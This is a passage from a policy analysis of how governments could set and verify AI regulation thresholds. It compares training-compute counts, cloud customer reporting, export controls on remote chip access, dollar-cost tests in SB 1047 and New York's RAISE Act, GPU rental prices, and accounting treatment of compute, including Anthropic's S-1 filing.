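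The cluster test was based on peak speed, while the order's model threshold was based on total training compute, set at 10^26 operations. The test's threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster half as large would take about two months, still a practical length for a training run, but its owner did not have to report it. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the test would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models, but thought the government would still learn which companies mattered most.

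The order's other provision told the Department of Commerce to make American cloud providers report any foreign person who used their services to train a model above the threshold. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry this out. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify who their foreign customers were and who ultimately owned them.

The proposal covered all foreign customers, however little they rented. Critics, including a telecommunications committee that advises the US president, argued that such broad checks would harm privacy, put American providers at a disadvantage and do little against cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues left that dispute aside and argued for checks only on customers who rent enough compute for frontier AI. They also wanted the checks to cover American customers, because American developers reported their own training runs under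 the order and nobody was responsible for checking those reports against a provider's records.

The customer-identification rule was still a proposal when the order was revoked in January 2025, and the cluster reports lost their legal basis at the same time. Ansari argues that the order still showed that governments can run reporting systems based on compute. That seems too generous, since the scheme lasted less than fifteen months and its main duty for cloud providers never took effect.

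### Remote access to chips in 2026

The US government returned to the question of cloud customers through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over the internet did not count as an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia.

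In January 2026, the US government began to cover remote users in its export licence conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the final recipient of certain chips exported to China to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence. Data centres must investigate their customers, including who directly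 or indirectly owns them. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule sets its limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's test. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several whose networks let them operate as one.

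| | Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | Executive Order 14110, customer rule | BIS rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking | A foreign customer trains a model above 10^26 operations | Computing power above 12 million units for a company from China or another listed country |
| Who has the duty | Owner or developer of the cluster | American cloud provider | Chip exporter or data centre |
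| Duty | Report location and computing power | Identify the customer and report the run | Investigate the customer and obtain a licence |
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Proposed January 2024; order revoked January 2025 | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The new rule doesn't enforce any training compute threshold. A data centre has to know who its customer is, but not how many operations went into a model, and a customer from an unrestricted country can pass 10^26 operations without triggering any duty. The restriction covers running models as well as training them. The rule does push data centres to investigate who owns their large customers, which Heim and colleagues wanted as the starting point for verification. An AI regulator could later use the same information, but only if a law gave it access.

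Details may still change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already supplied customers from restricted countries have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing they supply to these customers separate from the rest.

Tang reports that the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. The Cloud Security Act, which two representatives introduced in June 2026, would allow cloud providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. In IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, says it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. The need for such a law suggests that providers see a legal risk in reporting now.

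### Checking declared and undeclared runs

The EU has no comparable customer rule for cloud providers, and the European Commission relies mainly on what developers tell it. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues distinguish between two ways a developer could break the rules. It could declare a model but understate the compute, or not declare the model at all.

A regulator can check a declared compute figure by comparing several estimates. The AI Act requires developers to document the compute used to train a model, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission can demand these documents. It could then check whether the hardware method, the formula based on parameters and data, and the energy use lead to similar estimates. For example, in a run of 70 million GPU-hours on H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, the chips alone would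 use up to about 49 gigawatt-hours.

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between estimates as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. This test would catch a large misstatement, but it would miss a developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations and reported 9 × 10^24, a difference of little more than a factor of two. Erben and colleagues point out that honest estimates can differ by that much. All the figures compared also come from the developer, which could adjust them to agree.

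With records from a cloud provider, the Commission could compare the developer's figure for training compute with the chips and hours that the provider billed. The billed amount would be only an upper limit on the compute used for training, and a regulator would need the provider's measurements to separate the training run from the developer's other work on the same chips.

Finding undeclared runs is harder because the regulator has no figure to check and may not know which company to ask. Erben and colleagues suggest identifying everyone who had enough compute. Cloud providers could report customers who rent more than a set amount, and a regulator could map large clusters from company announcements, chip sellers' reports and, as a last resort, satellite images and energy data. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which could together perform 10^26 operations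 in just over eight days at 40% utilisation. The map would show only who owns the machines, so a regulator would still need the customer reports to find companies that rent.

A regulator could also test a finished model to estimate how much compute was used to train it. Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its pretraining compute, so unexpectedly good results from a model reported as below the threshold might point to unreported compute. But better algorithms and post-training could also explain those results, so the test could justify questioning the developer but couldn't show that it had lied.

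Employees may know more than any of these methods could reveal. The EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law, already applies under the AI Act. Erben and colleagues suggest that the Commission consider whether AI companies and cloud providers need stronger protections. A whistleblower can explain what a computing job was for, which can't be learned from a bill or a power reading, even when the machines are outside Europe.

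The most thorough proposal combines logs on the chips themselves, regular inspections and tracking of chips through the supply chain. Erben and colleagues say the technology isn't available yet and would need cooperation from governments and chip makers around the world. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes working towards such a system in stages, with anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and, later, inspections to confirm them. In one version, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, without learning anything about the content of their work. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but it may equally be answering users, so the auditor would still need a way to tell training from inference.

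### Privacy, borders and business ties

Critics could object that cloud providers would be monitoring their customers for governments. Heim and colleagues reply that the checks would cover only a few companies with very large computing jobs, and that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on data about companies. Most of the information already exists in billing and maintenance systems, and providers could share it with the government only when they have good reason to suspect a violation.

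This reply answers concerns about personal privacy better than concerns about trade secrets. A competitor can learn a good deal about a developer's next model from how many chips the developer uses and for how long. Heim and colleagues concede that detailed measurements of how a job uses its chips could also expose something about the customer's data, and they want clear limits on what providers collect, store and share.

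The problem is worse across borders. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or rely on other governments. Those governments may not trust one another with the information. Heim and colleagues cite a Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and US surveillance orders in 2022 that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Customers might also move to countries with fewer checks, taking business away from providers in stricter ones.

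Heim and colleagues suggest that when a customer is based in an allied country, the provider could report to that country's government, which would share information with Washington under an agreement between the two. They also propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. The United States could require participation in exchange for access to advanced chips, but this would risk American chip sales and would work only while the United States and its partners led in chip making.

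Erben and colleagues offer a more modest solution for Europe. Developers could ask their cloud providers for usage records and give them to the Commission as proof of compliance, without any law forcing the providers to cooperate. This would avoid most of the cross-border difficulty, since developers would be sharing information about themselves. Honest developers close to the threshold would have a good reason to do this. Although a developer hiding a training run would not, its refusal might at least help the Commission decide where to look.

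Cloud records are least independent when the provider and the developer are the same company or have close financial ties. Google trains models in its own data centres, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Both sides gain from faster progress, and Heim and colleagues warn that this gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection in these cases, and perhaps later licences for providers or limits on the partnerships. They would also bar companies from avoiding the rules by calling their own AI divisions internal users rather than customers.

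## Cloud prices and thresholds set in dollars

A contract to rent chips states a price as well as a number of GPU-hours. California's SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### The cost test in SB 1047

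The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required each developer to make a reasonable estimate of its training cost, using the average price of cloud computing on the market when training began. Under the bill, a company with its own chips or a private discount would have used the average market price instead of what it actually paid. Price changes after training began would not have affected the calculation.

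The bill's rule on fine-tuning worked the same way. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model only if it also cost more than $10 million. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, that much fine-tuning takes about 21 million GPU-hours, which cost more than $10 million at any price above $0.48 per GPU-hour. One-year contracts for H100s have typically cost at least three times that since 2023, so in practice the operation count would have decided every case.

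Because a model had to meet both the compute threshold and the cost threshold, the cost threshold could only narrow the bill's scope. This fits the bill's finding that academic researchers and start-ups should have access to compute. The cost threshold also limited what the state could do later. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation, but the $100 million figure would have stayed in the statute and risen with consumer prices. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million GPU-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. If better algorithms had made models trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold to that level, but those models would have stayed exempt because they cost only about $14 million to train.

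SB 1047 would also have given cloud providers a duty that the enacted state laws lack. Anyone operating a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and fast connections would have needed written procedures for customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, including a way to assess whether they intended to train one. A cloud provider knows its own prices, but it would also have needed to estimate the market average to tell whether a planned run was covered.

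### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill with a similar cost test, in 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Its duties applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

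A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. This would have closed much of the distillation gap in today's laws. A student model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations from a 10^26 teacher takes about 5.6 million GPU-hours, or about $11 million at $2 an hour. The student would have been a frontier model in New York, although it is below even the EU's threshold. However, a company that only distilled other developers' models would have had no duties until it had spent $100 million on its distilled models.

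Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with the cost tests still in it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she and the legislative leaders had already agreed to replace them with the $500 million revenue test. The act does not take effect until 2027, so no developer had to apply the cost tests.

New York dropped the cost test to match California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California had already left such a test out of SB 53. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Morrison Foerster points out that the amended RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. A $100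 million cost test would have excluded nearly all of them anyway.

### What a GPU-hour has cost since 2023

The price of a GPU-hour depends heavily on how long the customer commits to renting. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Contract customers commit for months or years, often pay about a quarter in advance, and usually get a lower rate.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the rental market, includes prices for Nvidia's H100 back to 2023 in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract and on-demand ranges below leave out the cheapest quarter and the most expensive quarter of prices. The composite index is an average weighted toward the biggest cloud companies. The last column shows what 10^26 operations would cost on one-year contracts, assuming they take 70 million GPU-hours.

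| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract | Cost of 10^26 operations at the contract price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 | $189–238 million |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 | $186–231 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | $154–175 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $133–147 million |
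| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $126–147 million |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $102–137 million |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $105–144 million |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $140–189 million |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 | $147–189 million |

The price of a one-year contract fell by more than 40% between early 2023 and October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that providers had plenty of chips at the time and competed on price to keep them in use. Most people in the industry expected the H100 to keep losing value as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, made computing cheaper.

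Instead, the price of a one-year contract rose by almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35 at the middle of the range. Demand grew quickly as people used AI agents for long tasks, generated images and video, and ran more open-weight models. Memory prices also jumped. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres as a result. AI companies that already had H100s renewed their contracts, so few chips returned to the market. By March it was nearly impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

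On-demand prices barely moved. Providers usually set a fixed rate and rarely change it, so a shortage first shows up as a lack of available chips. The composite index fell slightly, from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while contract prices rose.

Blackwell prices moved much faster. In April 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) reported that the B200's rental price had more than doubled in six weeks on an index run by Ornn, a trading platform for compute. Ornn's September prices show the H100 up 22% in a month as companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져* (2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24. EconoTimes published two later readings, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

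| Date in 2026 | Type of price | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Ornn index | – | $2.03 | $2.31 | – |
| Late April | Ornn index | – | $3.15 | $4.95 | – |
| 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | – |
| Mid-October | Transactions with smaller cloud companies | $2.74 | – | – | – |
| Mid-October | Median advertised price | $3.53 | – | – | – |
| 28 November | Implied rental price | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

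The rows use different methods, so they don't form one continuous series. The table shows the B200's price nearly doubling, but data from Silicon Data, another price tracker, show a much smaller rise over roughly the same months. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that B200 spot prices rose 28% between May and November 2026, while prices rose 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts.

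Cloud companies' list prices differ even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists July prices for H100s from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 at the largest. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) reports that Amazon charged $5.97 in October for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, so the shortage may be easing.

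### How a price change moves the threshold

A run of 10^26 operations that takes 70 million GPU-hours costs $140 million at $2 an hour and $280 million at $4. Its cost equals SB 1047's $100 million threshold at about $1.43 an hour. In October 2025 a quarter of one-year contracts cost $1.45 an hour or less, so the cheapest contracts could bring the run's cost down to about $100 million, but the average price was still above $1.43.

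At 50% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million GPU-hours. At the typical contract price of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025, the run would have cost $95 million, below SB 1047's $100 million threshold, and the bill would not have covered it. If the developer had started the same run in March 2026, at $2.35, it would have cost $132 million and the developer would have had all of the bill's duties.

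The type of price matters as much as the date. The middle of the on-demand range in October 2025 was $2.60, and at that price the same run costs $146 million. SB 1047 did not specify whether to use on-demand or contract prices, or how to weight a small provider against Amazon. One developer could have averaged long-term contract prices and another the advertised rates, and both assessments might have been reasonable.

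The newer B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so at 40% utilisation 10^26 operations take about 31 million GPU-hours on B200s. The run would cross $100 million at about $3.24 per GPU-hour. It would have cost $71 million at Ornn's early March price and $153 million at its late April price. A frontier developer would rarely rent its whole cluster at short-term rates, but the bill did not exclude those rates from the average.

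Training in 8-bit arithmetic roughly halves the hours again. On H100s, 10^26 operations would then take about 35 million GPU-hours, which would cost more than $100 million only at prices above $2.86 per GPU-hour. The middle of the one-year contract range was below that price from early 2024 until at least April 2026. Heim and Koessler's estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million also implies far fewer than 70 million GPU-hours. At these costs, a model could have passed 10^26 operations without being covered, and the $100 million threshold would have determined coverage for many developers.

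### What the same run costs on owned chips

A rental price includes the cloud company's profit and a charge for the risk that its chips will stand idle. A developer that buys its chips avoids these charges but has to pay for the machines in advance and bear that risk itself. Its cost for one training run is the chips' purchase price multiplied by the share of their working life that the run uses, plus electricity and maintenance.

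IntuitionLabs estimates that owning an H100 becomes cheaper than renting one after about 18 to 24 months of heavy use. At $2 an hour, renting for that long costs roughly $26,000 to $35,000, so owning the chip for that long costs about the same. Spread over a four-year working life, this comes to $0.75 to $1.00 per hour. A run of 70 million GPU-hours would then cost about $53 million to $70 million, compared with $140 million at the rental price. If the chip works for six years, the run would cost about $35 million to $47 million. Electricity and repairs after the first two years would add to these figures, but probably not enough to reach $100 million.

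How long a chip lasts is disputed. SemiAnalysis reports that financial analysts had criticised cloud companies for assuming that chips last six years, and 정 writes that the short seller Michael Burry accused large technology companies in 2025 of assuming long lifetimes to inflate their profits. The shortage has since strengthened the case for longer lifetimes. Some customers renewed H100 contracts in 2026 at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

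These estimates show why SB 1047 used market prices even for developers with their own chips. If each developer had used its actual costs, two companies could have trained identical models on identical chips, and only the one that rented would have passed $100 million. Google and other companies with large data centres would have had the best chance of staying exempt. A common market price removes that advantage, but a company could have spent $60 million on a run and still had to treat it as costing $140 million.

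### Whether dollars are a better measure

The main argument for a dollar threshold is that it tracks who can afford frontier training. Heim and Koessler saw cheaper chips as a reason to raise compute thresholds, and a dollar threshold makes that adjustment automatically. It also makes sense to reserve expensive duties, such as the yearly audits in SB 1047, for companies that can pay for them.

The same automatic adjustment can exempt powerful models. At the one-year contract price, $100 million bought about 4.7 × 10^25 operations on H100s in early 2023 and 8.4 × 10^25 in October 2025. By March 2026, higher prices had reduced this to 6.1 × 10^25. Over longer periods, chips have tended to improve faster than their prices have risen, so a fixed dollar threshold should allow more computing over time. Because algorithms also improve, a cost test would exempt more capable models each year without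 anyone deciding that they were safe.

A dollar threshold also goes out of date as companies' budgets grow. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $100 million in roughly a day. SB 1047 would have raised its $100 million threshold only with consumer prices, by a few per cent a year, while Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. This matters little for a rule meant to catch every frontier model, but the threshold would no longer separate the most expensive training runs from ordinary ones.

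The hardest practical problem is finding the market price. Most rental volume is in contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis says that AI labs dominate the four- and five-year deals, many for tens of thousands of chips. The companies that a frontier law is meant to cover therefore buy where prices are least visible. They know what they pay, but a regulator checking their estimates would mostly find advertised rates.

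US financial regulators have run into the same problem. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, published a request for comment in the Federal Register on contracts whose value depends on the price of compute. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026) summarises the commission's concerns that the market is fragmented, that most prices come from opaque private deals, and that compute may not be standardised enough to have a single price. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the commission asked what share of transactions have undisclosed prices and whether it should allow contracts that settle on a price it cannot verify. It also asked how to stop a company that sells compute from manipulating an index. Under SB 1047 the developer would have assessed the cost of compute itself, and would have had a reason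 to prefer a low figure.

A regulator could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing one official price every January for a named chip and contract length. Every developer that started training that year would use it, so none could gain by choosing a different index. This would in effect set a new compute threshold each year, because dividing $100 million by the official price gives a fixed number of GPU-hours, which a standard utilisation figure converts into a fixed number of operations. The regulator could publish that threshold directly, without studying the rental market.

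## Accounting standards and triggers based on spending or revenue

Auditors check large companies' revenue and spending every year, but no outside body checks their training compute. Lawmakers could therefore apply AI rules to any company whose revenue or research spending exceeds a certain amount, such as $500 million, instead of counting operations. A spending test would also avoid the need to find a market price for computing, since a company's accounts record what it paid. However, accounting standards classify computing costs by the type of contract and the purpose of the work, so two companies that each perform 10^26 operations can report very different costs.

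Listed companies in the EU and much of the world follow international standards, whose names begin with IFRS or IAS. American companies follow the Accounting Standards Codification, whose chapters have names such as ASC 842.

### When rented chips count as a lease

IFRS 16 and ASC 842 define a lease in nearly the same words. A contract contains a lease if it gives the customer the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment.

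An asset can be identified because the contract names it or because the supplier has only one that would do. It isn't identified if the supplier could swap it for another throughout the contract and would gain from doing so. Replacing a broken machine doesn't count as a swap. A share of a larger asset qualifies only if it is physically separate, like one floor of a building, or makes up nearly all of the asset's capacity.

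A customer controls the asset if it gets almost all the economic benefit of using it and decides how and for what purpose to use it. Both standards give the example of a three-year server contract that contains a lease. The supplier maintains the server and replaces it only if it fails, while the customer decides which data to store on it and how to fit it into the business.

An on-demand cloud customer gets whichever chips are free, so it is buying a service. A developer that takes 20,000 particular chips in one hall for three years, and decides what they run, probably has a lease. Many large contracts fall in between, because the provider promises a certain number and type of chips but can choose which machines to use. The accountant has to judge whether the provider could in practice move the customer to other machines. Few providers have another 20,000 connected chips idle, so a very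 large order is more likely to be a lease even if the contract lets the provider swap machines.

A company with a lease of more than a year records the right to use the machines as an asset and the payments it still owes as a liability. It can leave leases of a year or less off the balance sheet, and this exemption would cover most clusters that a developer rents for a single run. With a service contract, the company records the cost as it uses the capacity, and its promise to keep paying in later years appears only in the notes to the accounts.

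### Research costs, software and customers

Under ASC 730, American companies generally treat research and development as an expense in the year they do it. But if they buy equipment that could also serve other purposes, they record it as an asset and count only each year's depreciation, the part of the purchase price assigned to that year, as a research cost.

The international standard, IAS 38, separates research from development. A company must capitalise development costs, meaning record them as an asset and spread them over later years, once it can show that:

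- the project is technically feasible;
- it intends to finish the project;
- it will be able to use or sell the result;
- the result will probably bring in money or savings;
- it has the resources to finish;
- it can measure the cost reliably.

Another American standard, ASC 350-40, covers software for a company's own use. This includes programs that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy, which is how most people use frontier models. The standard originally divided projects into stages and required companies to capitalise most costs of the middle stage, when programmers build the application. An amendment in September 2025 removed the stages. Under the amendment, a company starts capitalising when its managers have committed the money and completion is probable. Completion is not probable while the software has novel or unproven features that testing has not yet resolved,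 or while the company is still substantially changing what the software must do. Companies must apply the amendment in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027 and may adopt it earlier.

The standards have no rule for training an AI model. A developer usually learns what a frontier model can do by testing it during and after training, so the uncertainty lasts almost to the end and most of the cost is expensed as research. Later fine-tuning that adapts a proven model to a known product is easier to capitalise. A company could expense its pretraining and capitalise part of its post-training, although a law like California's counts both.

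Inference for paying customers normally goes into cost of revenue, the direct cost of what a company sells, because it delivers something a customer has bought. American securities rules require companies to show these costs separately. Inference used to write synthetic data, generate attempts for reinforcement learning or run agents for the company's own researchers belongs in research and development. The cost of serving free users is a borderline case, which a company might put in cost of revenue or in marketing.

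### One training run in three sets of accounts

This example again uses the developer that reaches 10^26 operations with 20,000 H100s in 146 days, or 70 million GPU-hours. It assumes that renting a chip costs $2 an hour whatever the length of the contract, and that buying one with its share of the server costs $30,000. In the second case, the developer rents the cluster for three years, pays monthly, treats the whole price as rent and discounts future payments at 8% a year.

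| | On demand | Dedicated cluster, three-year lease | Owned chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the run | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Cash paid in the first year | $140 million | $350 million | $600 million, plus electricity and upkeep |
| Asset at the start | None | About $930 million | $600 million |
| Liability at the start | None | About $930 million | None, unless the company borrows |
| First-year expense | $140 million | About $375 million | $150 million over a four-year life, $100 million over six, plus electricity and upkeep |
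| Part of that expense for the 146 days | $140 million | About $150 million | $60 million or $40 million, plus electricity and upkeep |

The leased cluster's first-year expense is $375 million, more than the $350 million rent, because the company records the lease as a debt, and interest on that debt is highest at the start. About $64 million of the expense is interest, which is recorded as a financing cost, not as research. By the third year, the total expense falls to about $325 million. American rules spread the cost evenly for some leases, but usually not when the payments add up to nearly all of the equipment's value, as they do here.

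If the provider could freely move the developer to other machines, the same three-year contract would count as a service. The developer would report $350 million of expense a year and no debt for future payments. It would disclose about $1 billion of commitments in the notes to its financial statements.

A test of $300 million in yearly computing expense would cover the developer with the dedicated cluster and exempt the other two. A test based on capital spending, the money a company puts into buildings and equipment, would cover only the owner. A developer that uses international standards could reduce its reported expense further. If it showed that its project met the IAS 38 conditions after 40% of an on-demand run, it would expense $56 million and capitalise $84 million. An outsider could add the two together, because IAS 38 also requires companies to disclose how much of their own development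 work they capitalised.

Old chips would cause the largest error. Once a developer has fully depreciated its chips, a new run on them adds no depreciation. Electricity for the chips in this run of 10^26 operations would cost at most about $4 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the accounts could show little other cost for it.

### Anthropic's filing

A US company has to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows outsiders how a frontier developer accounts for computing.

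Anthropic reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Most of it went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The split has to be an estimate because the company moves work around a shared pool of machines. Software assigns jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud providers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

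*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of revenue at $2.4 billion for the half-year. That is about 27% of the compute expense, which fits Anthropic's estimate. The article also puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but this is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense for the period, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, American accounting rules will require listed companies to show how much of each expense line is staff pay and how much is depreciation. Most payments for rented computing will fall into the remainder.

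*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital projects in the same six months. That was about a twentieth of its compute expense, because cloud companies own most of the machines it uses. A capital spending test would have shown one of the world's largest AI developers as a fairly small buyer of equipment.

On 2 November Anthropic added results for July to September. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent almost $10 billion on compute in those three months, up from $5.6 billion in the previous quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than Anthropic pays on multi-year contracts. Because about half of the spending was at these higher prices, the number of operations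 probably rose by less than the almost 80% increase in spending.

The amended filing also lists $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), citing Renaissance Capital, puts the payments due in the 12 months after September at about $69.8 billion. Roughly $213.8 billion of the total belongs to contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met.

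Anthropic had left its overall total blank, and reporters who read the October version arrived at different totals. Forlini reports $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully reports $630 billion for seven contracts, and Kahn reports as much as $750 billion including equipment leases. A regulator would need to know which contracts a figure covers and whether the company has to pay if it stops using the machines. Tully reports that it does for 70% of the $630 billion.

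Anthropic is also changing its contracts. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Tully adds that in some cases Anthropic will buy the chips itself. More of its computing will therefore appear as assets, debts and depreciation in future accounts. A spending test that counted only payments to cloud companies would wrongly show a slowdown.

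### What a regulator could infer

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent enough on compute to train many models above every threshold in force. If $5 billion of its first-half compute expense went to research, that would have bought 2.5 billion H100 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, enough for about 35 runs of 10^26 operations. The accounts don't show whether the company did 35 such runs, five much larger ones, or thousands of experiments with none above the threshold. Chip prices also vary too much to convert total spending into operations.

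A regulator can draw a firmer conclusion from a small bill. At $1.38 an hour, the cheapest H100 price IntuitionLabs listed in July 2026, the 70 million GPU-hours needed to reach 10^26 operations cost about $97 million. A company that owns no chips and spent $20 million on computing in a year can't have rented that much at that price. This reasoning only works if the accounts cover all the computing used, and a developer may get free capacity from an investor or use chips it has already written off.

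The accounts are more useful for deciding whom to question. They can show which cloud company a developer pays, and that company holds the billing records that Heim and colleagues want regulators to use. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, went to Microsoft. Spending commitments also give early warning of growth in computing. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion over 12 months, while its current rate of compute spending is almost $40 billion a year, so its computing will probably grow a great deal whatever happens to revenue.

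Accounts usually arrive late, though, and private companies often publish none. OpenAI's 2025 figures became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the third-quarter figures Anthropic published were unaudited. A training run that began in January could finish in June, but auditors might not sign that year's accounts until the following spring. An accounting test can identify a company that was large last year, but it can't identify a dangerous run in advance, as a compute estimate made before training can.

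### Regulating the company

Entity-based regulation applies duties to a company because of what the company is or spends, and those duties cover everything it develops. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They propose spending on AI research and development as a trigger.

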